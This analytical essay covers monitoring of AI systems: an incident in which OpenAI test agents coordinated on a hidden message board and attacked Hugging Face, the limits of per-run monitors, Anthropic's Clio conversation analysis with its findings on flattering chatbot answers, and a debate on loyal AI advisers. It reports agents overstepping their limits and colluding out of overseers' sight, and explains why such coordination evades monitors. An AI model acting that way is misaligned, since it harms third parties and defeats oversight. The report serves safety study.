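Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs, each of which was one agent's attempt at one task. About 1,200 agents joined the main message board, and by the end of 13 July they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. A person reading one every ten seconds without sleeping would need eight days to read them all.

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some agents became coordinators and assigned work to others, which passed parts of it on. On 11 July, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

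A monitor that reads one run at a time can miss this because each run shows only part of what happened. On the evening of 11 July, for example, one agent only opened four files in a public Hugging Face dataset. Other agents had put data taken from the company's servers in those files. The agent that opened them never entered the servers itself, so a monitor would need information about where the files came from to detect that it was using the results of a break-in.

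Comparing runs can reveal a pattern even when no single run looks serious. Suppose a monitor scores each run for suspicious behaviour from 0 to 100 and flags those above 90. In 20,000 ordinary runs, about 200 score 30 or more for innocent reasons. Then 700 agents work together, and each scores 40. The monitor flags none of them, but about 900 runs now score 30 or more. If the runs are independent, the ordinary number typically varies by about 14 between batches, so a rise of 700 is far too large to be chance. The rise could still have an innocent cause, such as a faulty task that makes hundreds of agents behave oddly at once, but it would give people a reason to investigate.

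In July, a much simpler count might have been enough. Agents that were supposed to be isolated had no good reason to leave messages for one another. A monitor set to alert people when 50 agents had written to the same part of the store would have alerted them within three hours of the first message on the main board, about 50 hours before agents obtained data from Hugging Face. This indicator does not depend entirely on hindsight, because people at OpenAI had seen agents use the store this way in May and June.

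A monitor reading a single run could still have flagged the message board, because one agent that found it reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". But the monitor could not have shown whether that agent had one correspondent or a thousand, which matters to whoever must decide whether to interrupt an expensive test.

Future groups of agents may be less obvious. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* predicts that individual transcripts will stop revealing coordination. The commenter also expects each employee who handles alerts to be responsible for hundreds or thousands of agents and to see only AI-written summaries of what those agents did.

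Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack and used about $400,000 in computing credits. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so the three investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The model overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and often described the agents' conduct too charitably. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They still learned far more in six days than they could have without it.

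### Ten thousand false alarms

Monitoring every run can also produce far more false alarms than real detections, because harmful runs are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 runs a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On a typical day it catches 9 or 10 harmful runs (10 × 0.95 = 9.5) and raises about 10,000 false alarms (999,990 × 0.01), so about one flag in 1,050 is correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking one day's flags takes about 834 hours, or a full day's work for more than 100 people.

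This happens because there are so many harmless runs, even though the monitor is right about 99% of them. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag at most one in about 105,000 harmless runs.

A second system could sort the flags before people see them. If it passes on 90% of the genuine flags and 1% of the false ones, people receive about 109 a day, of which 8 or 9 are genuine, and can check them in nine hours. But the company then catches only about 86% of harmful runs, because the second system dismisses some that the first one found. The 1% figure is also optimistic, because the harmless runs that the first system flagged are likely to be the difficult cases.

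The proportions were different in July. If OpenAI launched 20,000 runs and 1,200 of them used the message board, the same monitor would flag 1,140 of those and about 190 others, so roughly six in seven flags would be correct. But staff would have to take such a day seriously after months in which nearly every flag was false. Grouping similar flags could help, because nine flags that all mention the same message board stand out among 10,000 with nothing in common.

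### OpenAI's new rules for monitoring and pausing

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or trial-and-error training. For its more powerful Astra class, it requires monitoring whenever the models have access to tools. These requirements cover tests like those in July, which ran without such monitors.

The monitors alert security and research staff, and OpenAI's goal is for this to happen within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected. The most serious alerts go to people on call at any hour, who may end the experiment. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers, and eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases.

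The most important change may be that, under the new rule, doubt about a serious alert should lead to a pause. When on-call staff had similar doubts on 27 June, they judged that the run did not need to stop, and it continued. As with the E-Mini's five-second pause, nobody has to understand the whole incident first.

If both 30-minute targets are met, a decision to pause comes about an hour after the monitor finds something. That would have left plenty of time in July, when more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the first theft of data. But it would be too late in the earlier example of a process that doubles every ten minutes, where the harm becomes irreversible after an hour.

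The rule will also be hard to keep if it often interrupts harmless work. If only one in 1,000 of the false alarms in the invented example counted as serious, staff would face ten serious false alarms a day and have half an hour to disprove each. Researchers whose experiments kept being interrupted would have good reason to ask for a higher threshold.

OpenAI's revised incident plan is meant to specify which behaviour requires escalation, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The behaviours it lists include unauthorised coordination between separate runs. OpenAI is also installing more sensors on its computers and networks, but it does not describe a monitor that compares the reasoning of many runs to find such coordination.

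Outsiders have been able to check little of this. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could examine, agreed on a list of seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. They accepted no payment except the free computing credits, and they say the report marks any important removal. But their review did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned changes, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the early warnings and for the claim that the new monitors would have caught the attack. In a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot".

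Some evidence suggests that people have noticed faster since then. In the September incident that Pistillo and colleagues use as an illustration, a person at OpenAI was reviewing the agent's behaviour within 20 minutes, but the run continued for hours, so noticing was no longer the slowest part of the response. It is unclear whether the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply.

### What an earlier alert could have changed

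An earlier alert would have been most useful between 8 and 11 July, when OpenAI could have ended the runs before any agent entered Hugging Face. OpenAI did end them within hours of the actual alert on 19 July. An alert after 13 July would have been too late to prevent the attack, because Hugging Face had already shut the agents out. It could still have protected OpenAI's own systems and let Hugging Face find out several days sooner who had attacked it.

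Before July, people had warnings but misjudged them, so a more sensitive monitor would not have solved the problem. The team that saw the agents' behaviour in late May did not convey its significance to the leaders who handled the failure of the store in July. Those leaders treated the failure as a security fault, so they blocked the weakness that the agents had used, rebuilt the store and let testing resume two days later. The agents were still inclined to look for another way to communicate.

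Stopping in May would have given the agents less time, and it might also have changed how they behaved in July. During the weeks when agents could use the first message board, OpenAI was training the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication, which probably made the idea of a message board more obvious to the agents in July.

Other causes had little to do with alerts. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for the software store, which could reach the internet. It also gave some of them enough computing time to keep working for days on tasks they could not solve. Separate logins, a store without internet access and a rule that lets agents give up would each have reduced the danger even if nobody had been watching.

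The power to intervene was also divided between the two companies. Hugging Face knew about the attack but could only lock the agents out of its own systems. OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know what they had done. If each agent had carried an identity tied to its owner, as in the DeepMind plan, the two companies might have made contact sooner, though these agents were using other people's credentials. Once OpenAI knew, it could end every run of the test without asking anyone else. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 different customers using models from several companies, no single organisation could have stopped them all.

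## Automated analysis of millions of chatbot conversations

The agents that attacked Hugging Face did their damage within days. Other harms may build up over months, for example if millions of people gradually leave their personal decisions to a chatbot. People would have plenty of time to respond but might never notice, because each user sees only their own conversations and little changes from week to week.

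Anthropic uses its own AI models to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Human readers could hardly do this work. If one conversation in 6,000 showed a serious problem, someone who read 100 a day would find a case about every two months and would have little idea whether such cases were becoming more common.

### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) described the original version of Anthropic's system. A model first reads each conversation and extracts features such as the language, the number of messages and what the user wanted. It summarises the request in a sentence or so, leaving out private details. Other software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.

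A standard method called k-means then sorts the summaries into groups. It places a chosen number of centres among them, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its summaries, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A request for help apologising to a sister and one for a way to say sorry to a brother would probably end up in the same group, although they share few words. A model then reads a sample of summaries from each group, writes a title and description, and arranges the thousands of groups under a few dozen broad headings.

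To protect privacy, Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts. A model also checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute that such protections are sufficient. They extracted medical details from invented conversations in their own copy of the system.

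Clio's minimum group size also delays detection. Suppose Clio shows a group only if it contains at least 50 accounts, and analyses one account in ten. About 500 people would need to share a new problem before analysts could see it. If 60 people have the problem now and the number doubles every month, it will reach 500 in about three months.

Clio is cheap and fairly accurate. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. They also tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations, and it sorted 94% of them into the correct topic out of 20. On a similar set about harmful topics, it got 84% right.

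### Abuse that single conversations hide

In one case, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff investigated the accounts, concluded that somebody was coordinating them, and removed them. Clio also found accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude.

These safety investigations work under different privacy rules. Clio keeps small groups, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts. People decide whether to ban an account, because a group may include innocent users.

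Clio can also reveal mistakes in other monitors. It showed that Anthropic's safety filters were flagging the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful, while often missing translations of sexually explicit text. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that something isn't happening, and that it is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

In February 2025, Anthropic used Clio to begin an index of how people use Claude at work and planned follow-ups every six months, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The company now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it let outside researchers run studies with it.

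### Beliefs, values and actions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *Who's in Charge?* to look for a harm that develops slowly. They consider a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about an argument with her partner. The chatbot could distort her view of reality by assuring her, with little evidence, that he is manipulating her. It could distort her value judgement by telling her to put self-protection first when she cares more about keeping the family together. Or it could distort her actions by writing a break-up message that she sends unchanged and later regrets.

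A conversation seldom reveals what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the features of a conversation that make such distortion more likely. They rated each kind as none, mild, moderate or severe. For reality distortion, a mild case might be a chatbot failing to correct a wrong statistic. In a moderate case it supports a questionable belief, and in a severe one it confirms a delusion or invents information.

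The sample consisted of 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining 110,233. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the whole sample:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
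| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe potential for reality distortion is rare, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. The risk also varies by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The figure for software is low partly because the first model removed purely technical conversations before the second rated them.

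Users mostly asked for the responses they got. They asked whether they were in the wrong or requested a message they could send, and they rarely objected to the answer. Reality distortion most often came from flattering agreement with something the user already believed.

In some conversations, people appeared to have acted on a false belief or regretted following the chatbot's advice. Sharma and colleagues found signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and signs of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then came back to say the words hadn't sounded like their own.

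### A check on 50 conversations

To check the ratings, a person rated 50 English-language conversations on seven scales: the three kinds of distortion and four conditions that might make it more likely, such as emotional distress or dependence on the chatbot. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time.

That is decent agreement on such subjective questions, but errors of one level can greatly distort the measured rate of severe cases. The sample had about 1,100 conversations rated severe for reality distortion and 6,100 rated moderate. If 500 of the severe cases were really moderate, the model would have been off by only one level each time, but the true rate of severe cases would be just over half the published rate.

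Harmless conversations could distort the figure too. If the model wrongly gave a severe rating to 1 in 100 of the conversations it read, those mistakes alone would produce about 1,100 cases. A test on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low.

Other errors make the figures too low. In a separate test, the first model wrongly removed about 12% of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential. Many people who regret taking a chatbot's advice presumably never go back to tell it. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not precise estimates. The study is good evidence that these conversations happen regularly and cluster in personal topics, but I would not put much weight on the difference between 1 in 1,300 and, say, 1 in 3,000.

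### Rising rates and favourable ratings

Detecting slow harm requires records that span a long period, but Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, which the company keeps for longer. The share of these conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025.

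The rise came soon after Anthropic released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued over several months, so the releases probably don't explain all of it. Personal topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to confide in a chatbot.

The mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, of which 500 are complaints about simple mistakes and 20 have disempowerment potential. A year later, a better model makes fewer mistakes, and the complaints fall to 100. If nothing else changes, 20 of the 600 rated conversations now have disempowerment potential, so the share has risen from 2% to 3.3%. Anthropic could avoid this problem by assessing a random sample every month and keeping only the totals, without storing anyone's conversations for longer.

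Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were lower than average where users appeared to have acted against their values, partly because the researchers counted expressions of regret as a sign of this. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Because the people most affected may be among the most satisfied, user satisfaction is a poor way to detect this kind of harm.

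### Heavy use and loss of control

The amount people use AI is simpler to count than disempowerment, but it doesn't measure the same thing. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that if everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered in any important sense. A programmer who decides what to build and can tell whether it works may have gained control by writing less code.

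For *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a Stanford-led team studied 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. More than half involved consequential tasks, which affect other people or are hard to undo, according to Anthropic's summary. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations the user set the direction, and users generally adapted what Claude wrote. A measure of adoption would count all these conversations the same, regardless of how consequential the task was, who set the direction, or whether the user adapted the output.

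Setting the direction does not guarantee control either, because a user may approve work without understanding it. The forum post suggests testing this by sending people examples that they should reject. For example, an editor might approve 98% of the articles that an AI system drafts, either because the drafts are excellent or because she has stopped reading them. If her employer plants serious errors in 20 drafts and she approves 18 of them, she is no longer checking the work effectively.

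A commenter on the post notes that such tests mostly catch the failures their designers expect. They also miss failures of the institution. The editor might spot all 20 errors but report them to a manager who fears legal liability or takes months to reply.

### Effects outside the conversation

Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, and people use other chatbots differently. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares data on ChatGPT and Claude and finds that making decisions ranks very highly among the uses of ChatGPT, while for Claude, advising and teaching others also rank highly. The rates for Claude could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for chatbots in general.

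A company could also mistake a change in its customers for an improvement. Suppose Anthropic trains Claude to stop writing break-up messages, and the people who want them move to a competitor. Anthropic's figures would improve while just as many people sent messages they regretted. Detecting this would require figures from several companies. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave the rating model, so other companies could apply the same definitions.

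Conversations also provide little evidence of what happens later. The study rated each conversation separately, so someone who asked for advice on a minor decision every day for a year would appear as hundreds of mild cases, if at all. Following that person over time would reveal the dependence, but the company would have to keep a more intimate record of their life. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards mainly examine single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time.

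Some aggregate effects would not show up even then. Suppose 5,000 residents ask a chatbot to help them comment on a planned road. Each comment accurately expresses its sender's opinion, but they all make the same few arguments in similar words, and the council stops taking written comments seriously. The residents have lost some influence over the council, but every conversation gets a rating of "none" because nobody has a false belief or acts against their values.

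This is closer to the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which shares two authors with the Claude study. Sharma and colleagues say they measured something narrower, a person's control within a particular situation. Evidence about the wider loss would have to come from councils, courts and employers as well as chatbots.

### Who must act on the warning

When Anthropic's system detects a violation of the company's rules, the results go to a safeguards team that can investigate and ban accounts. Asking Claude whether to leave a partner breaks no rule, so banning accounts is not an option. Addressing any harm from such conversations would mean changing how Claude responds, which only Anthropic can do. Users can change their own habits, but they have no way to decide together how Claude should treat them all.

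Anthropic published the study in January 2026, about seven months after the sharpest part of the rise. That may be soon enough for a harm that builds slowly, if a decision follows. The company suggested safeguards that detect patterns across a user's conversations, and education to help people notice when they are handing over their judgement. It did not set a threshold that would require it to act, or a date for acting.

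Anthropic also sells the product it monitors. If users like conversations in which Claude simply agrees with them, a version that challenges them more might lose customers. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that it also uses the topics found by Clio, the monitoring system, to create training material so that Claude refuses fewer requests. This may well benefit users, but it gives the company a commercial interest in what its analysts look for.

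Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence on whether Anthropic's training encourages disempowering answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 360 invented requests designed to provoke such answers, then selected those that scored best with a preference model, a system that developers use in training to predict which answers people will prefer. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers, so the training signal neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged them.

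### The case for letting the company watch

Despite this conflict of interest, the company is in the best position to do the monitoring. It already has the conversations, while public collections contain more casual use and may not represent how most people use AI. It can analyse a week of traffic soon after the week ends and change the model if it finds a problem. Sending millions of intimate conversations to a regulator would also create a new privacy risk. Anthropic tells users that its employees cannot read raw conversations when they use Clio to study general patterns.

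Anthropic has also published unflattering results about itself, but outsiders learn only what the company chooses to study and release. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could benefit from data about how people use Claude, which gives any AI company a reason to keep such data secret.

The 2026 pilot reduced that dependence somewhat. Researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR chose their own questions, and each group analysed roughly 250,000 conversations. Anthropic could review their work for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules, but it could not otherwise control their findings. None of the three projects repeated the disempowerment study.

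The outside researchers never saw the conversations, only the categories and the percentage in each. This protected users but made mistakes hard to catch. A badly worded question can lead Claude to sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody can read the originals to check. The researchers tested their questions on a public collection first, but some that worked well there gave misleading results on real Claude conversations. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run.

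An independent body could also plant examples by writing several thousand realistic conversations, having people rate them, and asking Anthropic to run them through its classifier without seeing the ratings. This would measure how often the classifier mistakes a harmless conversation for a severe one, without exposing any user's private life. Anthropic would still decide what to do about the results.

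## A trustworthy AI adviser for every person

A personal AI adviser would work for the person who consults it, not for the company or public body that runs a monitor. Some AI safety researchers think such advisers could make a central monitor unnecessary. If everyone had a competent, honest AI system that was loyal to them, people would ask it what was likely to happen. It would warn them of a harmful aggregate effect, and they would change what they were doing in time.

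This view assumes what researchers call single-single alignment, in which one AI system faithfully serves one principal. Its supporters argue that if developers achieve this at little extra cost, people should be able to avoid the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. They don't claim that anyone has achieved it yet.

### The production web

The argument goes back at least to a 2021 debate about a fictional story, which the AI researcher Andrew Critch published that March in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*. In the story, companies automate their management, then their engineering and nearly everything else, and those that refuse lose out to competitors. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, in a "production web" that makes goods very cheap. Even their boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people. By the time everyone knows that they don't,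 people depend on the web too much to stop it, and it gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen people need. No single firm causes the disaster, and it would happen in much the same way if different firms had automated first.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked how the shareholders in this story lose out. If a firm's automated chief executive really works for them, it can compete as hard as any rival and still give them the proceeds. Christiano also asked why the chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading, since the outcome would be a catastrophe for the firms as well.

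Critch replied that the boards would have given up such meetings by then. At first the automated executive checks in regularly. Then the board finds that the meetings slow the firm down and tells the executive to act without them. Even if the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

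Christiano considered such an executive plainly misaligned, because it keeps the board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants. Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree, with each board knowingly accepting a little less of it in return for speed. One participant suggested that the dispute might depend on how much work the check-ins take. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the executive was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and competition caused the rest of the drift. If each one took a large fraction of the effort that went into training the system, Christiano's description fits better.

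Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much firms lose by taking human purposes into account. Christiano thought the loss was very small. He estimated that if one investor reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99%, that investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the rate of saving, the fall is only about 31%, which makes his point stronger. Critch thought that small advantages would add up, because people who wanted influence would find it easiest to copy or invest in the most ruthless firms.

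Carl Shulman, who joined the debate on Christiano's side, pointed out that a few governments control most of the world's economic and military power. He argued that loyal advisers would tell these governments' leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them, and that there would be few enough leaders to strike a deal. Critch still put the chance of a race that ends in human extinction this century at 10% or more. Another participant worried that loyal but overconfident advisers might sincerely recommend automatic military threats, and that a war could then move too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman answered that AI capable enough to be given such powers should also be able to forecast that risk.

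### Ask first, then change course

Ryan Greenblatt updated the argument in the 2025 discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to ask AI systems what would happen under various forms of government and ways of aligning AI, and to choose something else if the answer is that people would lose all power. Shareholders, board members and voters would each have an AI representative that looks after their interests, and they could vote to change an organisation that was going wrong. Courts could deal with organisations that broke the rules.

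Greenblatt made an exception in the same comment, writing that "problems that require coordination to resolve might not be like this." He thought his main conclusion still held because he was not relying on cooperation. He thought people who want to keep their own power will do so for selfish reasons, so at least some people will stay in control, though he worried that they might be very few.

One critic replied that advice would take too long, because if AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for real people to decide will lose to one that doesn't. The critic imagined two rival teams of people and AI. The people in team A ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B ask for the same but insist on staying in charge. The critic expected team A to survive, but with its people no longer in control.

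Greenblatt didn't see why team B should be much weaker. Its AI could seek power in exactly the same way and still let people decide how to use its resources in the long run. Nobody would have to approve each action, so the principals could ask for advice without slowing anything down.

Greenblatt accepted that team B would suffer if alignment were still unsolved. In his rough calculation, B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from minus three months to plus three. With no delay, B wins half the time. If B spends a month on safety, it wins only when its lead is more than a month, which happens in a third of cases. If the safety work succeeds half the time, B ends up both ahead and safe in one case in six. That is a severe loss, but Greenblatt thinks it would happen only once, whereas his critic expects safety to remain a disadvantage indefinitely.

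Greenblatt also conceded that his argument was not conclusive. In principle, people could all look after their own interests and still end up with almost nothing, because each person's actions harmed the others. He found no convincing case in the paper that this would happen. But the possibility is hard to dismiss, because it could happen even if people were sensible and their advisers were honest.

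### An honest warning to 100 firms

Suppose 100 firms each have a truthful AI adviser. A firm that hands more of its decisions to AI gains 3, but every firm, including that one, loses 0.1, perhaps because markets become harder for anyone to understand or correct. If a firm asks its adviser whether to do this, the correct answer is that it would gain a net 2.9 (3 − 0.1).

If all 100 firms take it, each gains 3 but bears 100 costs of 0.1, which total 10, so it ends at −7. The table shows one firm's result, depending on what the others do.

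| Other firms that delegate | Result if this firm holds back | Result if it delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 29 | −2.9 | 0 |
| 50 | −5 | −2.1 |
| 99 | −9.9 | −7 |

Now each adviser warns its firm that everyone is heading for −7. A firm that held back alone would get −9.9. Delegating is better by 2.9 in every row, both before and after the warning, so all the firms still delegate even though they know about the danger.

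Early experience would also be misleading, because the first firms to delegate would look like a success. As long as fewer than 30 firms have delegated, those that have delegated are better off than if no firm had, and only the others are losing money.

A warning can still change what people do when they have misjudged their own interests. If a firm expected to earn 3 from delegating but would actually lose 0.05, a good adviser would tell it so, and it would stop.

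The size of the firms also matters. Suppose the total harm stays the same, so that each firm loses 10 if all of them delegate, but only three firms share the market. When one firm delegates, it and each of the others lose about 3.3, which is more than the 3 it earns. An honest warning is then enough to deter firms from delegating, without any agreement. With four firms, the loss is 2.5, so a firm again gains by delegating. Much of the disagreement between Shulman and Critch is therefore about whether the future will have a few large players that bear most of the harm they cause or many small ones that bear almost none of it.

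### Agreements that bind

The advisers could do better by recommending a conditional agreement, in which each firm promises to hold back if all the others promise too. If every firm signs, each ends at 0, but if any firm refuses, the agreement lapses, they all delegate, and each ends at −7, including the one that refused. Signing can't make a firm worse off, so an adviser that cared only about its own firm would recommend it.

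However, an agreement that needs every firm to sign can easily fail. If each firm independently has a 99% chance of signing, the chance that all 100 do is only about 37%. The agreement could instead take effect once 80 firms have signed. If exactly 80 sign, each of them ends at −2 and each of the 20 outsiders ends at +1. That is far better than −7 for everyone, but each firm would rather be an outsider, so the advisers might spend a long time trying to get other firms to sign first.

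The promise must also be enforceable, because a firm that signs and then secretly delegates still gains 2.9. If inspectors catch half of the cheats, the penalty has to exceed 5.8 to deter cheating. Somebody therefore has to inspect firms and collect penalties, which is most of the work that a central monitor would have done.

Stable cooperation is also possible if leaders face the same choice repeatedly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025 that defends the adviser view, predicts that they will. In the 100-firm example, every firm could hold back from delegating until one delegates, after which they would all delegate permanently. The first firm to delegate would gain 2.9 once and lose 7 in every later round, so it would do better to hold back even if it valued each round at only 30% of the one before.

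This should work well for a handful of governments that watch one another closely, but it works badly for 100 firms that sometimes make mistakes. If each firm has a 1% chance of delegating by accident in any round, at least one will do so in about 63% of rounds, and the punishment hurts everybody. A milder response, such as delegating for one round and then stopping, would help, but the firms would have to agree on that as well.

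The same notes give a good reason why AI might not make promises easier to trust. Before relying on another country's AI, a country would want its own AI to inspect that system's training data and code for hidden instructions. The other country would refuse until someone had checked that the inspecting AI wouldn't pass secrets home, and that check would meet the same objection.

Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the 2021 debate, was more hopeful. She argued that people could ask their loyal AI systems to design better ways of cooperating, and that the systems would have reason to make themselves more cooperative if they thought others might do the same. Advisers could draft and compare thousands of agreements faster than lawyers, which would shorten the negotiation. But people would still have to authorise somebody to make commitments on their behalf, and the households in the grid example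 had nobody with that authority.

### Does it get easier as everyone gets smarter?

David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, acknowledged that Greenblatt had raised an obvious objection that the paper did not directly address. He agreed that AI aligned with one person would naturally start working on such problems for that person. But he maintained that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve important collective problems in people's favour. He was not certain, and saw the question as whether these problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

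In one of Duvenaud's two illustrations, several small states are in an arms race, and each has a superb AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to it, or they might rush to make commitments they cannot take back, each hoping to force the others to give way. States with less capable diplomats might reject a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would eventually leave them powerless.

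In the other illustration, monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city, and some of them have sincere human advocates. But people in the city make all the important decisions, and some of those people care only about their own growth and security. The advocates see what is happening, but they can't earn money as freely as people who serve no monkeys, so they become a small, weak constituency. Governments and companies keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land, and the rent then bankrupts them.

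The monkeys fail because they remain weak, and the diplomats because of how they bargain. Greenblatt's answer to his critic applies to the monkeys. If loyalty barely handicaps a representative, it can earn as much as anyone else, so the monkey story is persuasive only if serving people remains a handicap year after year. His answer doesn't apply to the diplomats, who could be equally strong and still ruin one another. Duvenaud's main question is how hard it is to coordinate a way out. If it is very hard, he fears, people may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open."

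Experiments from 2025 provide a little evidence, and it is not encouraging. They use public-goods games, which have the same structure as the 100-firm example. In a simple version, four players have 10 points each and can put any number of them into a common fund. The fund doubles and the players share it equally. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20 points. A player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything ends with 25 and leaves them with 15 each. If nobody contributes, each stays at 10.

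*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested a range of language models in a game of this kind and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. Models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than the others. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) compared reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 with conventional ones such as GPT-4o in six games about cooperation and punishment. One was the ultimatum game, a simple form of bargaining in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. When the models interacted repeatedly, groups with more reasoning models cooperated less and earned less.

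The lower earnings are the more worrying result, because in repeated play the models that were better at calculating left their own groups with less. A model that keeps its points in a single round has correctly calculated that it earns more that way, just as an honest adviser would report a gain of 2.9.

Capability doesn't always work against cooperation, though. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also cites GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents shared a limited resource, and the models that used too much of it were often the smaller ones. These studies tested how models play games, not whether they can negotiate an enforceable agreement for the people who instruct them. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and much more capable systems have since replaced them. The results are a reason not to assume that smarter advisers will cooperate, but they don't settle Duvenaud's question.

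Better cooperation would not help everyone either. The agents that divided a simulated market between them cooperated well, at their customers' expense. If representatives become very good at making deals, people without a strong representative may end up worse off.

### Who asks, and for whom

Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, asked who the "we" was that would seek AI advice and then do something else. Greenblatt's description fits a person with a clear interest and the power to act on it, but Kulveit thinks few leaders are in that position. A chief executive or prime minister usually has to serve the institution, and gets status, money and some power in return. A ministry's AI system would probably serve the ministry too.

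A reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* uses the example of Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Centuries ago, the king had a real say in which customs duties his officials collected, and he could spend the money. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he no longer decides anything about them. People could likewise remain the nominal owners of companies and governments that AI runs.

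Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I lost a war and was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. On this reading, the example fits a violent takeover better than a gradual loss that nobody resists. The objection is historically fair, but it doesn't show that ministers today can easily redirect the institutions they lead.

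Kulveit also poses a dilemma about government AI. If it serves the state as a whole, no one person controls it, and people may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic starts to become a dictatorship. The notes raise two questions in response: why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals, and why an AI that served the state would not pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people. Duvenaud suggests that officials might fight over those goals. Some would want the AI to care about world peace and others would put national interests first, so it would receive muddled instructions that rival factions kept editing.

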